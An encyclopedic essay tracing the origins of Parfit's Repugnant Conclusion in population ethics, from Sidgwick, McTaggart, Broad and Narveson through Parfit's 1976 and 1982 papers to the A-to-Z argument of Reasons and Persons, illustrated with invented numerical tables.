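# The origins and original statement of Parfit's repugnant conclusion

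## The question of population size before Parfit

The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a population of ten billion or more people with a very high quality of life. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) gave it its name and standard statement in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit did not believe it, but it follows from the old and simple idea that the best outcome is the one with the most happiness. Philosophers working in what is now called population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, have spent much of their effort trying to avoid this conclusion. Henry Sidgwick, J. M. E. McTaggart, C. D. Broad and Jan Narveson each reached part of the problem before Parfit.

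### The terms

In this literature, a life is worth living when it is good for the person who lives it, whether or not it is useful to anyone else. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, defines the zero point in terms of neutral components of a life. A component, such as an experience, is neutral if the life goes exactly as well for the person with it as without it. A life has neutral welfare if it is as good for the person as a neutral component, and any life above that level is worth living. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain make lives go well or badly, would typically count an experience that is neither pleasant nor painful as neutral.

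Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, explains that a life can be barely worth living either because its ecstasies only just make its agonies worth enduring or because it is painless but drab. Both kinds of life are still slightly good on balance, so it would be a mistake to reject the conclusion because one pictures Parfit's huge population as wretched.

The Total Principle ranks outcomes by their total happiness minus misery in its hedonistic version, and by their total quantity of whatever makes life worth living in its non-hedonistic version. The Average Principle ranks outcomes by how well people's lives go on average. Parfit averages over whole lives because an average over only the people alive at a given time would rise if everyone except the best-off died. *The Repugnant Conclusion*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the two principles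 always agree when the number of people is fixed, so they can disagree only when that number changes.

The person-affecting view holds that the morality of human well-being concerns only what is good or bad for the people our acts affect. It does not start from a sum or an average of well-being. Philosophers often summarize the view with the slogan that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone.

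### Number times average

In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick came to the question of population size while clarifying whose happiness utilitarians should count. He included animals, as Bentham and Mill had. He also counted future people as much as present ones, because the date at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. But present choices affect how many future people there will be, so Sidgwick had to ask how many utilitarians should want.

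The answer assumes that life on average contains more pleasure than pain. Sidgwick knew that "thoughtful persons" had denied this, and replied that nearly everyone acts as if death were among the worst of evils. That is good evidence that people want to go on living, but not necessarily that they enjoy it. Given the assumption, more people at the same average happiness is plainly better on utilitarian terms. The question is harder when growth lowers the average. Sidgwick wrote that we should then weigh the happiness that the extra people gain against the happiness that everyone else loses. Population should therefore grow past the point of highest average happiness, which Sidgwick thought the economists of Malthus's school often took as the target. It should grow until the result of "multiplying the number of persons living into the amount of average happiness" is as large as possible.

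Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that 100 people live at level 10, for a total of 1,000. If the population grew to 120 and everyone lived at level 9, the total would be 1,080. The twenty extra people have 180 units of happiness between them, the original hundred have lost 100, and the balance is a gain of 80. So Sidgwick's rule favours the larger population although everyone in the original group is worse off. Now suppose that the average keeps falling at the same rate, by one level for every twenty people added:

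| People | Average level | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 120 | 9 | 1,080 |
| 140 | 8 | 1,120 |
| 150 | 7.5 | 1,125 |
| 160 | 7 | 1,120 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 |

Under the rule, the population should stop growing at 150 people, who live at level 7.5, far from the bottom of the scale. A different rate of decline would change the stopping point, but people would probably still live well above zero. As Parfit points out, it takes a lot of resources just to bring a person up to the level where life begins to be worth living, and those resources add nothing to the surplus of happiness over suffering. A planner who wanted the greatest real-world total would therefore not choose a vast population at the minimum.

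Sidgwick's passage stops short of the Repugnant Conclusion. Sidgwick was asking how far an actual population should grow under whatever limits the world imposes, and the later claim removes those limits. If all that matters is number times average, then for any population of $N$ people at level $h$, and any level $e$ above zero, however small, more than $Nh/e$ people at level $e$ would be better. For the hundred people at level 10, that means anything over 10,000 people at level 0.1. This follows from Sidgwick's formula by simple arithmetic, but Sidgwick did not spell it out. Arrhenius credits Sidgwick with having already noted the implication, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is right to say only that Sidgwick came close to acknowledging it.

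Sidgwick admits that the conclusion has "a certain air of absurdity" for common sense, by which he means its show of exactness about things that everyone knows nobody can really calculate. He replies that rough calculations go better if we keep the exact ideal in view, and he shows no sign of worrying that the ideal itself might be wrong. Later readers have had that worry. Quiggin (2026), in *Utilitarianism*, lists the population passage as one of three errors that Sidgwick brought into the theory.

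### McTaggart's oyster

McTaggart was a Cambridge metaphysician who believed that time is unreal and that reality consists of immaterial selves. His ethics supply a reason for adding value up. In *The Individualism of Value*, McTaggart (1908) argued that only conscious beings and their states are good or bad in themselves, and that a universe is good only in the way that a town is drunken. No town can get drunk, so when we call one town more drunken than another, we must mean that its inhabitants' aggregate or average drunkenness is greater. The essay uses the average when it applies this example to the universe, but elsewhere it treats the value in a universe as an aggregate of separate amounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *John M. E. McTaggart*, his settled view was that the total is what counts.

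Later writers cite an argument about time from the second volume of McTaggart's *The Nature of Existence* (1927, pp. 452–3). Broad (1938) quotes and analyses it in *Examination of McTaggart's Philosophy*. McTaggart starts from a principle he finds self-evident: other things being equal, the value of a state varies with how long it seems to last. He infers that a good of any finite intensity, lasting any finite time, may be surpassed by a much weaker good that lasts longer. He admits that many people would choose a million years of brilliant life, followed by annihilation, over any length of an "oyster-like life" with a slight excess of good in it. He thinks they would be wrong, because they find it hard to imagine the difference between an enormous stretch of time and a far longer one, and because they unreasonably discount events in the very remote future, such as annihilation.

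So McTaggart accepts the result, and his vocabulary is strikingly close to Parfit's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports him as noting that the conclusion would be repugnant to certain moralists, and as seeing no reason to think that "repugnance in this case would be right". However, the encyclopedia states the conclusion in terms of populations, with millions of barely worthwhile lives set against far fewer splendid ones, while the choice that Broad quotes from the same section is between two lives of different lengths. Getting from that choice to the population version requires the further premise that value adds up across people as it does across years. McTaggart seems to have held that premise, so the population version is a fair inference from his system, but the oyster example does not state it.

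McTaggart also held that love is supremely good, and whether this blocks the argument depends on how the doctrine is read. The encyclopedia takes it to mean that some amount of love is worth more than any amount of any other good. If so, a life with enough love would be better than the oyster's, however long the oyster lived. Broad reports the weaker claim that beyond a certain intensity, extra pleasure or knowledge adds less and less value, so there is a ceiling on the good that either can supply *in a finite time*. That ceiling limits only intensity, so the oyster's life could still be better if it lasted long enough. Broad's reading fits better with what McTaggart says about the oyster.

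Broad's own objections to the argument are good. The conclusion does not follow, because the starting principle compares states that differ only in duration, while the conclusion compares states that also differ in intensity. Value also might not grow without limit, but instead follow the law $v_t = V(1 - e^{-bt})$, always rising with the time $t$ but never passing the limit $V$. If the oyster's limit were lower than the value of the brilliant life, no number of years would make the oyster's life as valuable. Yet Broad also says that, where every intensity is constant, the idea that a weaker good will eventually overtake a stronger one has a good claim to be self-evident, which is hard to reconcile with this law.

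The shape of a life seems to have mattered most to Broad. A human life can have a pattern over time, like an opera performance, whereas the oyster's is like one note on a tin whistle. Broad doubted that it would be a mistake to prefer even fifty years of brilliant life to a billion years as a moderately happy oyster.

### Broad on the duty to add people

Eight years earlier, Broad had written about population directly in a short passage of *Five Types of Ethical Theory* (1930, pp. 249–50). He observes that a community could increase its total happiness by increasing its numbers, even though each member became less happy. If utilitarianism is true, bringing this about is a duty whenever the total goes up "in the least". Broad finds it perfectly plain that such an action, "so far from being a duty, would quite certainly be wrong". His argument is that utilitarianism is false because it implies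 a duty that does not exist. He gives no further reason for denying the duty, and a convinced utilitarian could reply, much as McTaggart did about the oyster, that we should give up the feeling of wrongness instead.

Broad may have got the idea from McTaggart, whose text he certainly knew. McTaggart died in 1925 and left instructions for Broad to see the unfinished volume through the press. In the *Editor's Preface*, Broad (1927) describes dividing it into numbered sections and compiling its index. McTaggart usually wrote five full drafts of a book, but the third draft of this one stopped at the end of section 567. Broad had to print the rest from the second draft, including the oyster passage in section 870, which McTaggart never finished revising. This was three years before *Five Types*, but nothing in the preface or the 1930 passage connects the two arguments, and Broad could just as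 easily have started from Sidgwick. It is also unclear whether McTaggart influenced Parfit. Parfit later compared a century of ecstasy with an eternity of drab life, which is very nearly McTaggart's choice, but in that paper he credits an unpublished essay by Jeff McMahan and does not mention McTaggart.

### Making people happy and making happy people

Sidgwick and Broad agreed about what utilitarianism implies but disagreed about whether to accept it. Narveson questioned whether utilitarianism has that implication. In "Utilitarianism and New Generations" (1967) and "Moral Problems of Population" (1973), he argued that happiness is good because it is good *for people*. On this view, making an existing person happier counts in its favour because someone is better off, but creating a new happy person makes nobody better off than they would otherwise have been, so the act is morally neutral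 as far as that person's happiness goes.

This needs two premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates in its account of person-affecting theories. The first is the slogan that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. The second is that existence and non-existence cannot be compared in value for a person, so nobody gains by coming into existence. If both are true, a comparison of two outcomes should leave out the welfare of anyone who exists in only one of them.

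Narveson's view reverses the result in Sidgwick's example. When the population grows from 100 people at level 10 to 120 at level 9, the original hundred lose 100 units between them. The newcomers' 180 units do not count as a gain, so the change is for the worse, and adding more newcomers would not alter that. Narveson's view would therefore block the Total Principle's argument for a vast population at the minimum.

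This change is also for the worse under the Average Principle, but that principle differs from Narveson's view. Suppose that twenty people at level 9 join the hundred and nobody else loses anything. The total rises to 1,180, so the change is an improvement under the Total Principle. The average drops to about 9.8, so the change is for the worse under the Average Principle, which is odd, given that no one has anything to complain of. On Narveson's view, the change is neither an improvement nor a change for the worse.

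The example works only because the same hundred people exist in both outcomes. If the two populations have no members in common, the view does not imply that either outcome is better. Parfit's later objections to Narveson depended on such cases.

By 1973, most parts of Parfit's argument had been published separately. Sidgwick had stated the formula and applied it to numbers of people, but only to populations that the world might actually support. McTaggart had taken the trade-off between quantity and quality to its extreme, and had even considered the charge of repugnance, but he was discussing lengths of life rather than numbers of people. Broad had reached the verdict that most later philosophers would share, but it concerned what we ought to do rather than which outcome is better, and his example does not require anyone's life to sink to the minimum. He avoided the conclusion by rejecting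 utilitarianism. Narveson instead reinterpreted it, giving a principled reason for leaving extra people out of the sum. Neither Broad nor Narveson had shown what problems would follow from giving up the Total Principle.

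## Parfit's papers of 1976 and 1982

Parfit began to set out those problems in *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, a short chapter in the 1976 collection *Ethics and Population*. He criticises Narveson and then Peter Singer, the Australian utilitarian, whose paper in the same collection tries to rescue something like Narveson's view. Parfit warns at the start that the difficulties face most people who give any weight to a utilitarian principle, not just utilitarians.

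### The woman who could wait

Narveson's view avoids the Total Principle only if coming into existence cannot benefit anyone. If it can, and the benefit is as large as all the happiness in the resulting life, then adding up benefits to people gives the same ranking as adding up happiness. McMahan (1981) explains this in *Problems of Population Theory*, crediting Parfit's unpublished work.

Parfit doubted Narveson's defence of this assumption. Narveson had asked with whom, or with what, we could be comparing a newly created happy person. Parfit replied that if we cannot compare life with non-existence, then we cannot benefit people by saving their lives either. If the objection is instead that the comparison has no subject, it holds only when nobody comes into existence, because a child who does come into existence can be the one who benefits. But Parfit granted the assumption for the sake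 of argument, because he thought the view failed anyway.

In his first case, a woman wants to become pregnant as soon as possible, but she has an illness that would give any child she conceives now a handicap. If she waited two months, the illness would pass and she would conceive a normal child. She decides not to wait. It seems clear that she should have waited, but it is hard to say whom she has harmed. Her child cannot complain that he would have been born later without the handicap, because she would then have had a different child. On one view of identity, a person has to come from the pair of cells he came from. On a rival view, he could have come from different cells if the resulting child were similar enough, but children conceived two months apart are as unlike as ordinary siblings. On either view, this child would never have existed if his mother had waited, and his life is worth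 living, so her choice was not worse for him.

Narveson could still point to the burden on her husband or her other children. Parfit therefore adds a case in which the effects on other people favour the wrong choice. Under a "Short Term Policy", the quality of life is slightly higher for the next three generations, lower for the fourth and much lower for several after that. But a major policy affects whom people marry and when they conceive. Parfit remarks in a note that even a fuel crisis changes the timing of many conceptions. By the fourth generation, the people alive are not the ones who would have lived under the alternative policy. The Short Term Policy is therefore worse for no one, and it is better for some people alive now, so the person-affecting view implies that we should choose it. This view gives the later collapse no weight at all, which goes further than giving the distant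 future less weight than the present, as someone might reasonably do.

Parfit called this the "Identity Objection". It is now known as the Non-Identity Problem, the problem of explaining what is wrong with a choice that lowers the quality of life in the future when different people would have existed if we had chosen otherwise. Parfit said in a later talk that the name comes from this difference in who exists. Distance in time does not cause the problem. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), Parfit describes a lazy technician who does not check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills or injures thousands of people. The same people would have been born if he had checked it, so he harms them in the ordinary way. A risky energy policy could lead to an equally terrible leak, but it would also change who was born.

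Some philosophers accepted the result. Thomas Schwartz, who had found the argument independently, concluded that we have no obligation to avoid lowering the quality of life in the further future. McMahan would sooner reject Schwartz's premise that we must owe our obligations to particular people, and notes that Schwartz hardly defends it. Narveson responded in 1978 by adding a rule that people choosing which child to have should have the happier one. This rule gives the right answer about the woman who could wait. But if she breaks it, nobody is worse off than they would have been, so the rule has no basis in a person-affecting view. The rule also gives no answer when the choice is between two groups of different sizes, one with more total happiness and the other with more per person.

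### Singer's best-off people

Parfit had considered a similar repair. We could say that it is worse to make "the resulting people" worse off than the resulting people would otherwise have been, where the phrase can refer to different people in different outcomes. He thought that this "seems a cheat", because it lets us say that the woman made her child worse off even though she did not make the child she had worse off. Population policy also changes the number of people, so we would still need to decide which of them to compare.

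Singer answered by comparing the best-off *P* people in each outcome, where *P* is the number who will exist in any case. Parfit noticed that "in any case" could mean two things. In what he called the Core Principle, *P* is the number who will exist whichever of the two compared outcomes we choose, while in the Hard Core Principle it is the number who will exist whatever policy we adopt.

To test the Core Principle, Parfit drew three populations as blocks, each twice the size of the one before. He assumed that growth lowers the average quality of life, and that some people are better off than others through luck and not injustice. These numbers are invented, but they fit his description:

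| Population | People | Level of luckier half | Level of unluckier half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 100 | 13 | 7 | 10 |
| B* | 200 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| C* | 400 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

When A* is compared with B*, *P* is 100. The best-off 100 people in B* live at level 11 and the people in A* average 10, so B* is better. When B* is compared with C*, *P* is 200. The best-off 200 in C* live at 9 and the people in B* average 8, so C* is better. When A* is compared with C*, *P* is 100 again, but nobody in C* lives above 9, so A* is better and the ranking is circular.

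Singer was tempted to accept this circle on the grounds that we take different people into account in each comparison. Parfit agreed that this is why the circle arises, but did not think it made the circle acceptable. Whichever of the three outcomes we picked, one of the others would be better, so we could not use the principle to decide what to do. Singer also hoped that such circles would not arise in the real world, but that was optimistic, because this one requires only unequal luck and a quality of life that falls as the population grows.

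The Hard Core Principle avoids this circle, since *P* stays the same throughout each decision. Let A* be the present generation, and assume with Singer that no feasible policy could shrink the population. *P* is then 100, and B* is the best of the three, because its best-off hundred live at 11, against 10 in A* and 9 in C*. So every couple should have four children. But once B* exists, the smallest possible next generation has 200 people, and C* is best. The generation after that should move on to D*, and Parfit traces this "downward slide" to Z*. At each stage the plan is to move once more and then stop, but the next generation has reason to move again. Singer had rejected the Total View because it led to a very similar conclusion.

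Parfit tried several ways to stop the slide from A* to C*. Singer could say that his principle only covers what we ought to do, so that moving straight from A* to C* is wrong but moving there through B* is right. That is coherent, but Singer wanted to rank outcomes as well as acts, and the ranking is still circular. He could fix *P* at 100 for the rest of history, but most later people would then be second-class citizens, which Singer rejected. He could forbid the first move because the second would follow from it, but one might just as well forbid the second because the first is right.

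Finally, he could allow populations to shrink. Parfit replies that, to prevent the conflict, the smallest possible third generation has to be the same size however large the second is. The only policy that guarantees this is for everyone to stop having children. *P* is then zero, and the principle has no implications.

The progression to Z* already uses a series of lettered populations, each larger and worse off than the one before. It is not yet the Repugnant Conclusion, because it follows from one unusual principle and Parfit does not say in the chapter that lives in Z* are barely worth living.

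### Mere addition in a footnote

Parfit gives a more general argument in note 11. Narveson had suggested a compromise between the Average and Total Views, on which adding happy people who affect nobody else cannot make the world worse. Suppose A contains 100 people at level 10, and A Plus contains the same 100 people and another 100 at level 4. On the compromise, A Plus is not worse than A. Let B contain 200 people at level 8. Compared with A Plus, B has a higher total, a higher average, no inequality and better lives for the worst off. So B is better than A Plus, and if A Plus is as good as A, then B is better than A. Parfit concludes, "We are back with the Total View". Strictly, this gives only the Total View's ranking of A and B, but the same steps can be repeated from B to C and on to Z.

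The argument is powerful because it assumes only that the extra people's existence is not bad, not that it is good. Parfit concedes in another note that a defender of the Average View could call A Plus worse because of its inequality. He replies that the people who supposedly suffer from this inequality would, if anything, be glad of it, since otherwise they would not exist.

However, the footnote overlooks that "not worse than" does not imply "as good as", a gap that McMahan credits the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin with pointing out. Suppose there is a third population, A++, in which the extra people are slightly better off than in A Plus. A++ is better than A Plus, yet we might think that neither is better or worse than A. If so, they cannot both be exactly as good as A, and the comparison is partly indeterminate. It then follows only that B is not worse than A.

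McMahan thinks the weakened argument keeps its force, because it would still show that Z is not worse than A, which is counterintuitive enough. But the weakened argument works for only one step and needs something more to reach Z. If some populations are not fully comparable, C might be no worse than B, and B no worse than A, while C is worse than A. The book's fuller version of the argument is the Mere Addition Paradox.

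### The "Overpopulation" drafts and the name

Parfit does not use the name "Repugnant Conclusion" in the 1976 chapter. He writes that Narveson finds the Total View "repugnant", and he applies the same word to the version of Singer's principle with second-class citizens. He refers readers to "Overpopulation: (1)", and perhaps a second part, for several further arguments. He hoped the first part would soon appear in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. McMahan cites a 1973 draft of "Overpopulation" that already had the mere addition argument on its fourth page. In 1981 he still described the work as unpublished.

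Parfit found it very hard to finish anything. In 1975 he reported that he had got stuck and was thinking of writing a book called "Future Generations", according to *Derek Parfit* (Dancy 2020), a memoir by a fellow philosopher and friend. His Oxford college, All Souls, later gave him until 1984 to produce a substantial book or leave.

Other people put the name into print while the drafts were circulating. William Anglin's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (1977), published in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, cites "Overpopulation, Part I" in its first note. Sikora's *Is it wrong to prevent the existence of future generations?* (1978) refers to "what Derek Parfit calls the repugnant conclusion". So the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a little misleading when it calls the 1984 wording Parfit's "original formulation". Anglin's title may not be the first printed use, because Sikora had written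 about the total and average principles in 1975, and other authors who knew Parfit's work were publishing on population in the same years. The name presumably comes from the drafts, although McMahan does not say whether the 1973 version had it.

The idea had also appeared in print without the name. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that under the total principle a population should keep growing as long as average utility falls slowly enough, however low it becomes. For example, if average utility halves every time the population quadruples, the total doubles each time, and the average approaches zero without reaching it.

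Sikora used the name "repugnant conclusion" but objected to it, arguing that the low-average world would be no worse than the actual one and that rival theories have the same implication. Suppose that sterile survivors of a nuclear war, whose lives are barely worth living, could raise a large generation of happy test-tube babies by making some sacrifice. A theory that never requires sacrifices to create people allows the survivors to refuse, which results in the low-average world.

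McMahan's replies are convincing. In the nuclear case, the low-average world has neither the larger population nor the greater total, so choosing it has little to do with Parfit's conclusion. And if the average life today were barely worth living, many people would be wrong to value their own lives. Even if Sikora were right about that, it would not help his case, because what seems repugnant is the claim that Z is *better* than A, not how bad things are in Z. Ryberg nevertheless sided with Sikora in *Is the repugnant conclusion repugnant?* (1996) and argued that the conclusion is acceptable.

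### From the drafts to the book

In spring 1982 *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published Parfit's sixty-page paper "Future Generations: Further Problems", his fullest treatment of the subject before the book. It deals with the identity argument, the Repugnant Conclusion, the Average Principle and mere addition, but it is unclear how much of it came from the drafts. McMahan's review, which appeared in October 1981, is the best guide to how these arguments stood just before publication. McMahan knew Parfit's unpublished work and had his help with the review, though Parfit may have changed the details before his own paper came out.

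McMahan, following Parfit, states the conclusion that for any finite population with a very high quality of life, some vastly larger population would be better, even though *each* person in it has a life barely worth living. Sikora had required only that the *average* quality of life be barely above neutral, so some people could be wretched while others flourished.

The Average Principle avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but implies that mere addition is bad when it lowers the average. Parfit thought it absurd to object to a lower average that "involves no loss of any kind".

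McMahan adds that the verdict depends on whose lives go into the average. Suppose 10,000 living people are all at level 1, and we can add either 100,000 people at level 5 or 1,000 people at level 50. The averages would be 4.64 and 5.45, so we should add the smaller group. Then we learn that a million people in the recent past also lived at level 1. If we count them too, the averages are 1.36 and 1.05, and we should add the larger group. Counting everyone who ever lives would remove the arbitrariness, but then whether someone should have a child today would depend partly on how well people lived in the Stone Age.

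Jonathan Glover had suggested in 1977 that perhaps some qualities make a life so valuable that no number of lesser lives could make up for their absence. McMahan thinks that mere addition is a problem for this view too. To stop the progression towards Z, Glover would have to protect these qualities for a few people at the expense of the total, the average, equality and the worst off. This is implausible if the protected level is high. If it is low, an enormous population living just above that level would still be better than a smaller one whose members are all extremely well off, which is a milder version of the conclusion Glover wanted to avoid.

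Much of this went into *Reasons and Persons*, with some changes. What Parfit still called the "Identity Problem" in 1983 became the Non-Identity Problem. In the chapter reprinted as *The Non-Identity Problem*, he states its factual premise as the Time-Dependence Claim, which says roughly that anyone not conceived when they were would never have existed. He also separates choices that affect only the identities of future people from choices that also affect their number. Parfit also gave the Repugnant Conclusion a threshold of ten billion people, whereas McMahan's version had applied to a high-quality population of any finite size.

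## The argument from A to Z in Reasons and Persons

Parfit (1984) sets out the argument in the ten pages of chapter 17 of *Reasons and Persons*. He postpones the question of how many people there should ever be, and asks how many there should be in some country, or the world, during a certain period. He had argued in the previous chapter that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, so he cannot leave extra people out of the sum as Narveson did.

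### The Happy Child

Parfit begins with a couple who are unsure about having another child. They would love him, and his life would be well worth living. His existence would not, on balance, be worse for anyone else. The couple have reasons on both sides, such as the effect on their careers, and they believe having him would be neither better nor worse for themselves. If an extra life worth living makes the outcome better, they have a moral reason to have him, and this reason may decide the matter. Other people think there is no such reason.

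Parfit then turns to cases in which a larger population lowers the quality of life. In what he calls the Down Escalator Case, each generation keeps growing despite this harm. Growth has temporary good effects, perhaps on the economy, but its bad effects, such as a smaller share of resources for each person, accumulate.

Some invented numbers illustrate the trap. Suppose a stable population would stay at level 100. Any generation that grows gets a temporary boost of 7, but each round of growth permanently lowers the level by 2. The first three generations all grow, and live at 105, 103 and 101. The fourth will live at 99 if it grows, which is worse than if nobody had ever grown. But if it stops, it loses the boost and lives at 94. So it has the same reason to grow as the first generation had, and so does every later generation.

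The decline is not worse for the people who live later, because different people would have existed without the growth. If we consider only the interests of everyone who will ever live, we must say the decline is for the better. Parfit concludes that avoiding this result requires a principle that is not about people's interests.

### Twice as many people

Parfit draws two populations, A and B, as blocks. The width of a block is the number of people, and its height is their quality of life. B has twice as many people as A, and they are all worse off than the people in A. Everyone within each population is equally well off, and nobody exists in both. Apart from this perfect equality, A and B could be the real results of slower and faster population growth over a century or two. Parfit asks which outcome would be better, not whether anyone acted wrongly. He means "better" in the sense in which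 it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake had not happened.

The life of each person in B is more than half as much worth living as a life in A. Parfit does not think we can measure this precisely. He means that the quality of life falls from A to B, but would have to fall again by much more than the same amount before life stopped being worth living. This is plausible if the people in B merely have worse housing, crowded schools, more pollution, less natural beauty and somewhat lower incomes.

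Someone who thinks the couple have no moral reason to have the Happy Child may also think that no number of extra lives could make up for the lower quality of life in B. People who think this often appeal to the Average Principle. Someone who thinks the couple do have a reason will probably accept that enough extra lives could make up for the lower quality of life, and then has to say how many would be enough.

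According to the Total Principle, B is better than A because it has twice as many people, each with more than half as much happiness as each person in A, and so more happiness in total. Parfit compares this to two bottles, each more than half full, which together hold more than one full bottle. For people who care about more than happiness, he replaces "happiness" with "the amount of whatever makes life worth living". Counting only the number of lives worth living would ignore how good each life is.

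### Down to Z

C is better than B for the same reason that B is better than A, and Parfit continues through the alphabet to Z, an enormous population living not much above the level where life ceases to be worth living. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, in which each step doubles the population and cuts the level by a fifth:

| Population | People | Level | Total, as a multiple of A's |
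|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 | 1 |
| B | 20 billion | 80 | 1.6 |
| C | 40 billion | 64 | 2.56 |
| M | 41 trillion | 6.9 | 281 |
| Z | $3.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.38 | about 127,000 |

The total grows by 60 per cent at each of the 25 steps from A to Z, since $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$. This Z is far larger than it needs to be to exceed A's total. Sidgwick's formula implies that Z has the greater total once its population exceeds A's population times A's level divided by Z's level. At level 0.38, about 2.6 trillion people would match A's total.

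Parfit would have called these levels far too precise. In chapter 18 he assigns 100, 76 and 58 to A, B and C, but says that he is only pretending to be precise. His argument does not depend on exact numbers. If the good in different lives adds up without limit, as it does under the Total Principle, then enough lives will contain more good than A, however small and hard to measure the good in each life is. The principle already ranks Z above A directly, so the argument in this chapter does not need the populations between them. Those populations do show how ordinary the first step is, since many people who would never choose Z might be willing to choose B.

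Parfit states on page 388 that for "any possible population of at least ten billion people" whose quality of life is very high, there must be "some much larger imaginable population" that would be better, other things being equal, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living". He adds that, as the name suggests, he finds this hard to accept. He does not claim that every larger population would be better, or that we could ever create one.

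Parfit explains the figure of ten billion in the next chapter. Many people would accept some loss of quality for greater numbers if the world were nearly empty. He compares a history in which Eve and Adam have splendid lives but no children with one in which millions of people have lives that are almost as good. Only people who think that numbers have no value, or who accept something like the Average Principle, would have to prefer the history with two people.

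On a more moderate view, every extra life adds some value, but the amounts shrink fast enough that the total never passes a limit. If successive lives add 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, their total value never reaches 2. Parfit thought most people with this view would say that the actual world, which then had several billion people, was already so close to the limit that extra people added practically nothing. He chose ten billion so that people who value numbers in a small world and people who never value them could agree that Z is worse than A.

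### Muzak and potatoes

Parfit asks us to imagine that the lives in Z are drab throughout, with very little happiness, rather than mixtures of ecstasy and agony. This stops us from rejecting Z merely because it contains a huge amount of agony. He compares Z to a heap of milk bottles that each hold a single drop but together may hold more milk than any other collection of bottles. We could pour all that milk into one jug, but nobody in Z ever enjoys more than a little happiness.

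The best-known description of these lives comes from "Overpopulation and the Quality of Life", an essay Parfit published two years after the book. He writes that the people in Z never suffer, but "all they have is muzak and potatoes". Muzak is the bland recorded music that shops play in the background. In an endnote to the corrected reprint of the book, Parfit recommends the essay for a revised version of the mere addition argument.

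The phrase makes Z easier to picture, but it also rules out things the 1984 description allowed, such as an hour of great music in a life at a very low level. Anyone who recoils from a Z of muzak and potatoes may therefore be reacting to the disappearance of great music, and not just to how little each person has. Parfit noticed this, and wrote in the same essay that it would be less repugnant to prefer Z if everyone there had one of the best experiences in life once, with muzak and potatoes for the rest.

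One could also object that such a life would not be worth living, because most people would find it unbearably dull. If so, a life of muzak and potatoes would fall below the point where life is worth living, when lives in Z are supposed to be just above it. We would then be right to think Z worse than A, but for a reason unrelated to the Repugnant Conclusion.

In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) accepted much of this and called his earlier description "too simple". Some people in such conditions could live fairly well by composing long poems in their heads or thinking about intellectual problems, as some political prisoners have done in solitary confinement. Others would find life there worse than nothing. He therefore suggested that the inhabitants of Z should be much simpler beings than us, with slight pleasures like those of cows munching grass or lizards basking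 in the sun.

Imagining lizard-like lives makes it more believable that they are just above zero, because a lizard presumably does not mind the lack of conversation. But it also means comparing humans with something like lizards instead of comparing two human populations, and people may have other reasons for preferring humans. The original argument only requires that some lives are barely worth living, so it does not depend on either picture. If muzak and potatoes are not enough, we can add whatever would bring the life just above zero.

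Parfit's 2016 paper also describes a "Short-Lived Z", whose inhabitants might each live for a single ecstatic hour. He found the Repugnant Conclusion significantly less repugnant in this case, because some of the best things in life would still exist. So his reaction depended on what the lives contain as well as on how much good is in each.

### Testing a principle with an impossible case

In the real world, nobody could choose between A and Z, and some people argue that we can therefore ignore the comparison. Parfit replies by distinguishing two kinds of impossibility. A case is *deeply* impossible if it would require a major change in the laws of nature, including the laws of human nature. It is *technically* impossible if we only lack the means to bring it about.

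Parfit's example of deep impossibility is the Utility Monster, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick had used against utilitarianism. The Monster gets so much more happiness from any resources than other people do that utilitarians apparently ought to give it everything. Several billion people would then be living on starvation rations, and a small fraction of the Monster's resources would relieve them. For total happiness to be greatest when the Monster keeps those resources, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as the life of anyone we know. Parfit argues that we cannot imagine such a life even dimly, so a utilitarian can reasonably doubt what Nozick's example shows.

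Parfit calls Z "another Utility Monster", but its extra happiness comes from the number of lives and not from the quality of one life. We can imagine a life that is barely worth living, and we can imagine very many such lives, so Z is only technically impossible. In the book, Parfit says that even a deeply impossible case may partly test a principle. The 1986 essay is stricter and rules out any case we cannot imagine, but Z is acceptable by that standard too.

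A footnote in the essay gives a good reason not to excuse a principle just because we cannot do what it recommends. Suppose someone believes that only the prevention of suffering matters. On this view, the best outcome would be the painless destruction of all life on Earth, since nothing would ever suffer again. If this person agrees that such an outcome would be very bad, they cannot defend the view by saying that we are unable to bring that outcome about, because the view implies that our inability is regrettable.

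A similar objection is that, on some economists' versions of the law of diminishing marginal utility, a fixed stock of resources would produce the most happiness if it supported as many people as possible at the minimum. Parfit's point about the resources needed to bring each person up to zero answers this, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose there are 1,000 units of food, each person needs 10 units to reach level zero, and each person's level is the square root of the units they have beyond that. Ten people would have a total of about 95, fifty would have 158, and ninety-nine, each barely above zero, would have only 31. The best population is fifty, with each person at about level 3.2.

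This is a good reason not to worry that utilitarian governments will try to create Z, but it does not answer the objection to the principle. If it took no resources to bring a person to level zero, a thousand people sharing the same 1,000 units would have a total of 1,000, while a hundred thousand people would each live at level 0.1 and have a total of 10,000. The total would keep rising as the population grew. As Parfit says, we only need to change some assumptions about resources to make Z possible, and whether Z is better than A should not depend on how much food it takes to keep someone alive.

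The conclusion also includes the phrase "if other things are equal", and a defender of the Total Principle might say that other things are never equal. Parfit asks which other moral principle Z would violate. Z might be unjust if earlier generations had lived well and left their descendants with almost nothing. But we can imagine a history in which every generation lives as people do in Z. Nobody is then worse off than anyone else who ever lives, so if Z still seems worse than A, injustice cannot be the reason.

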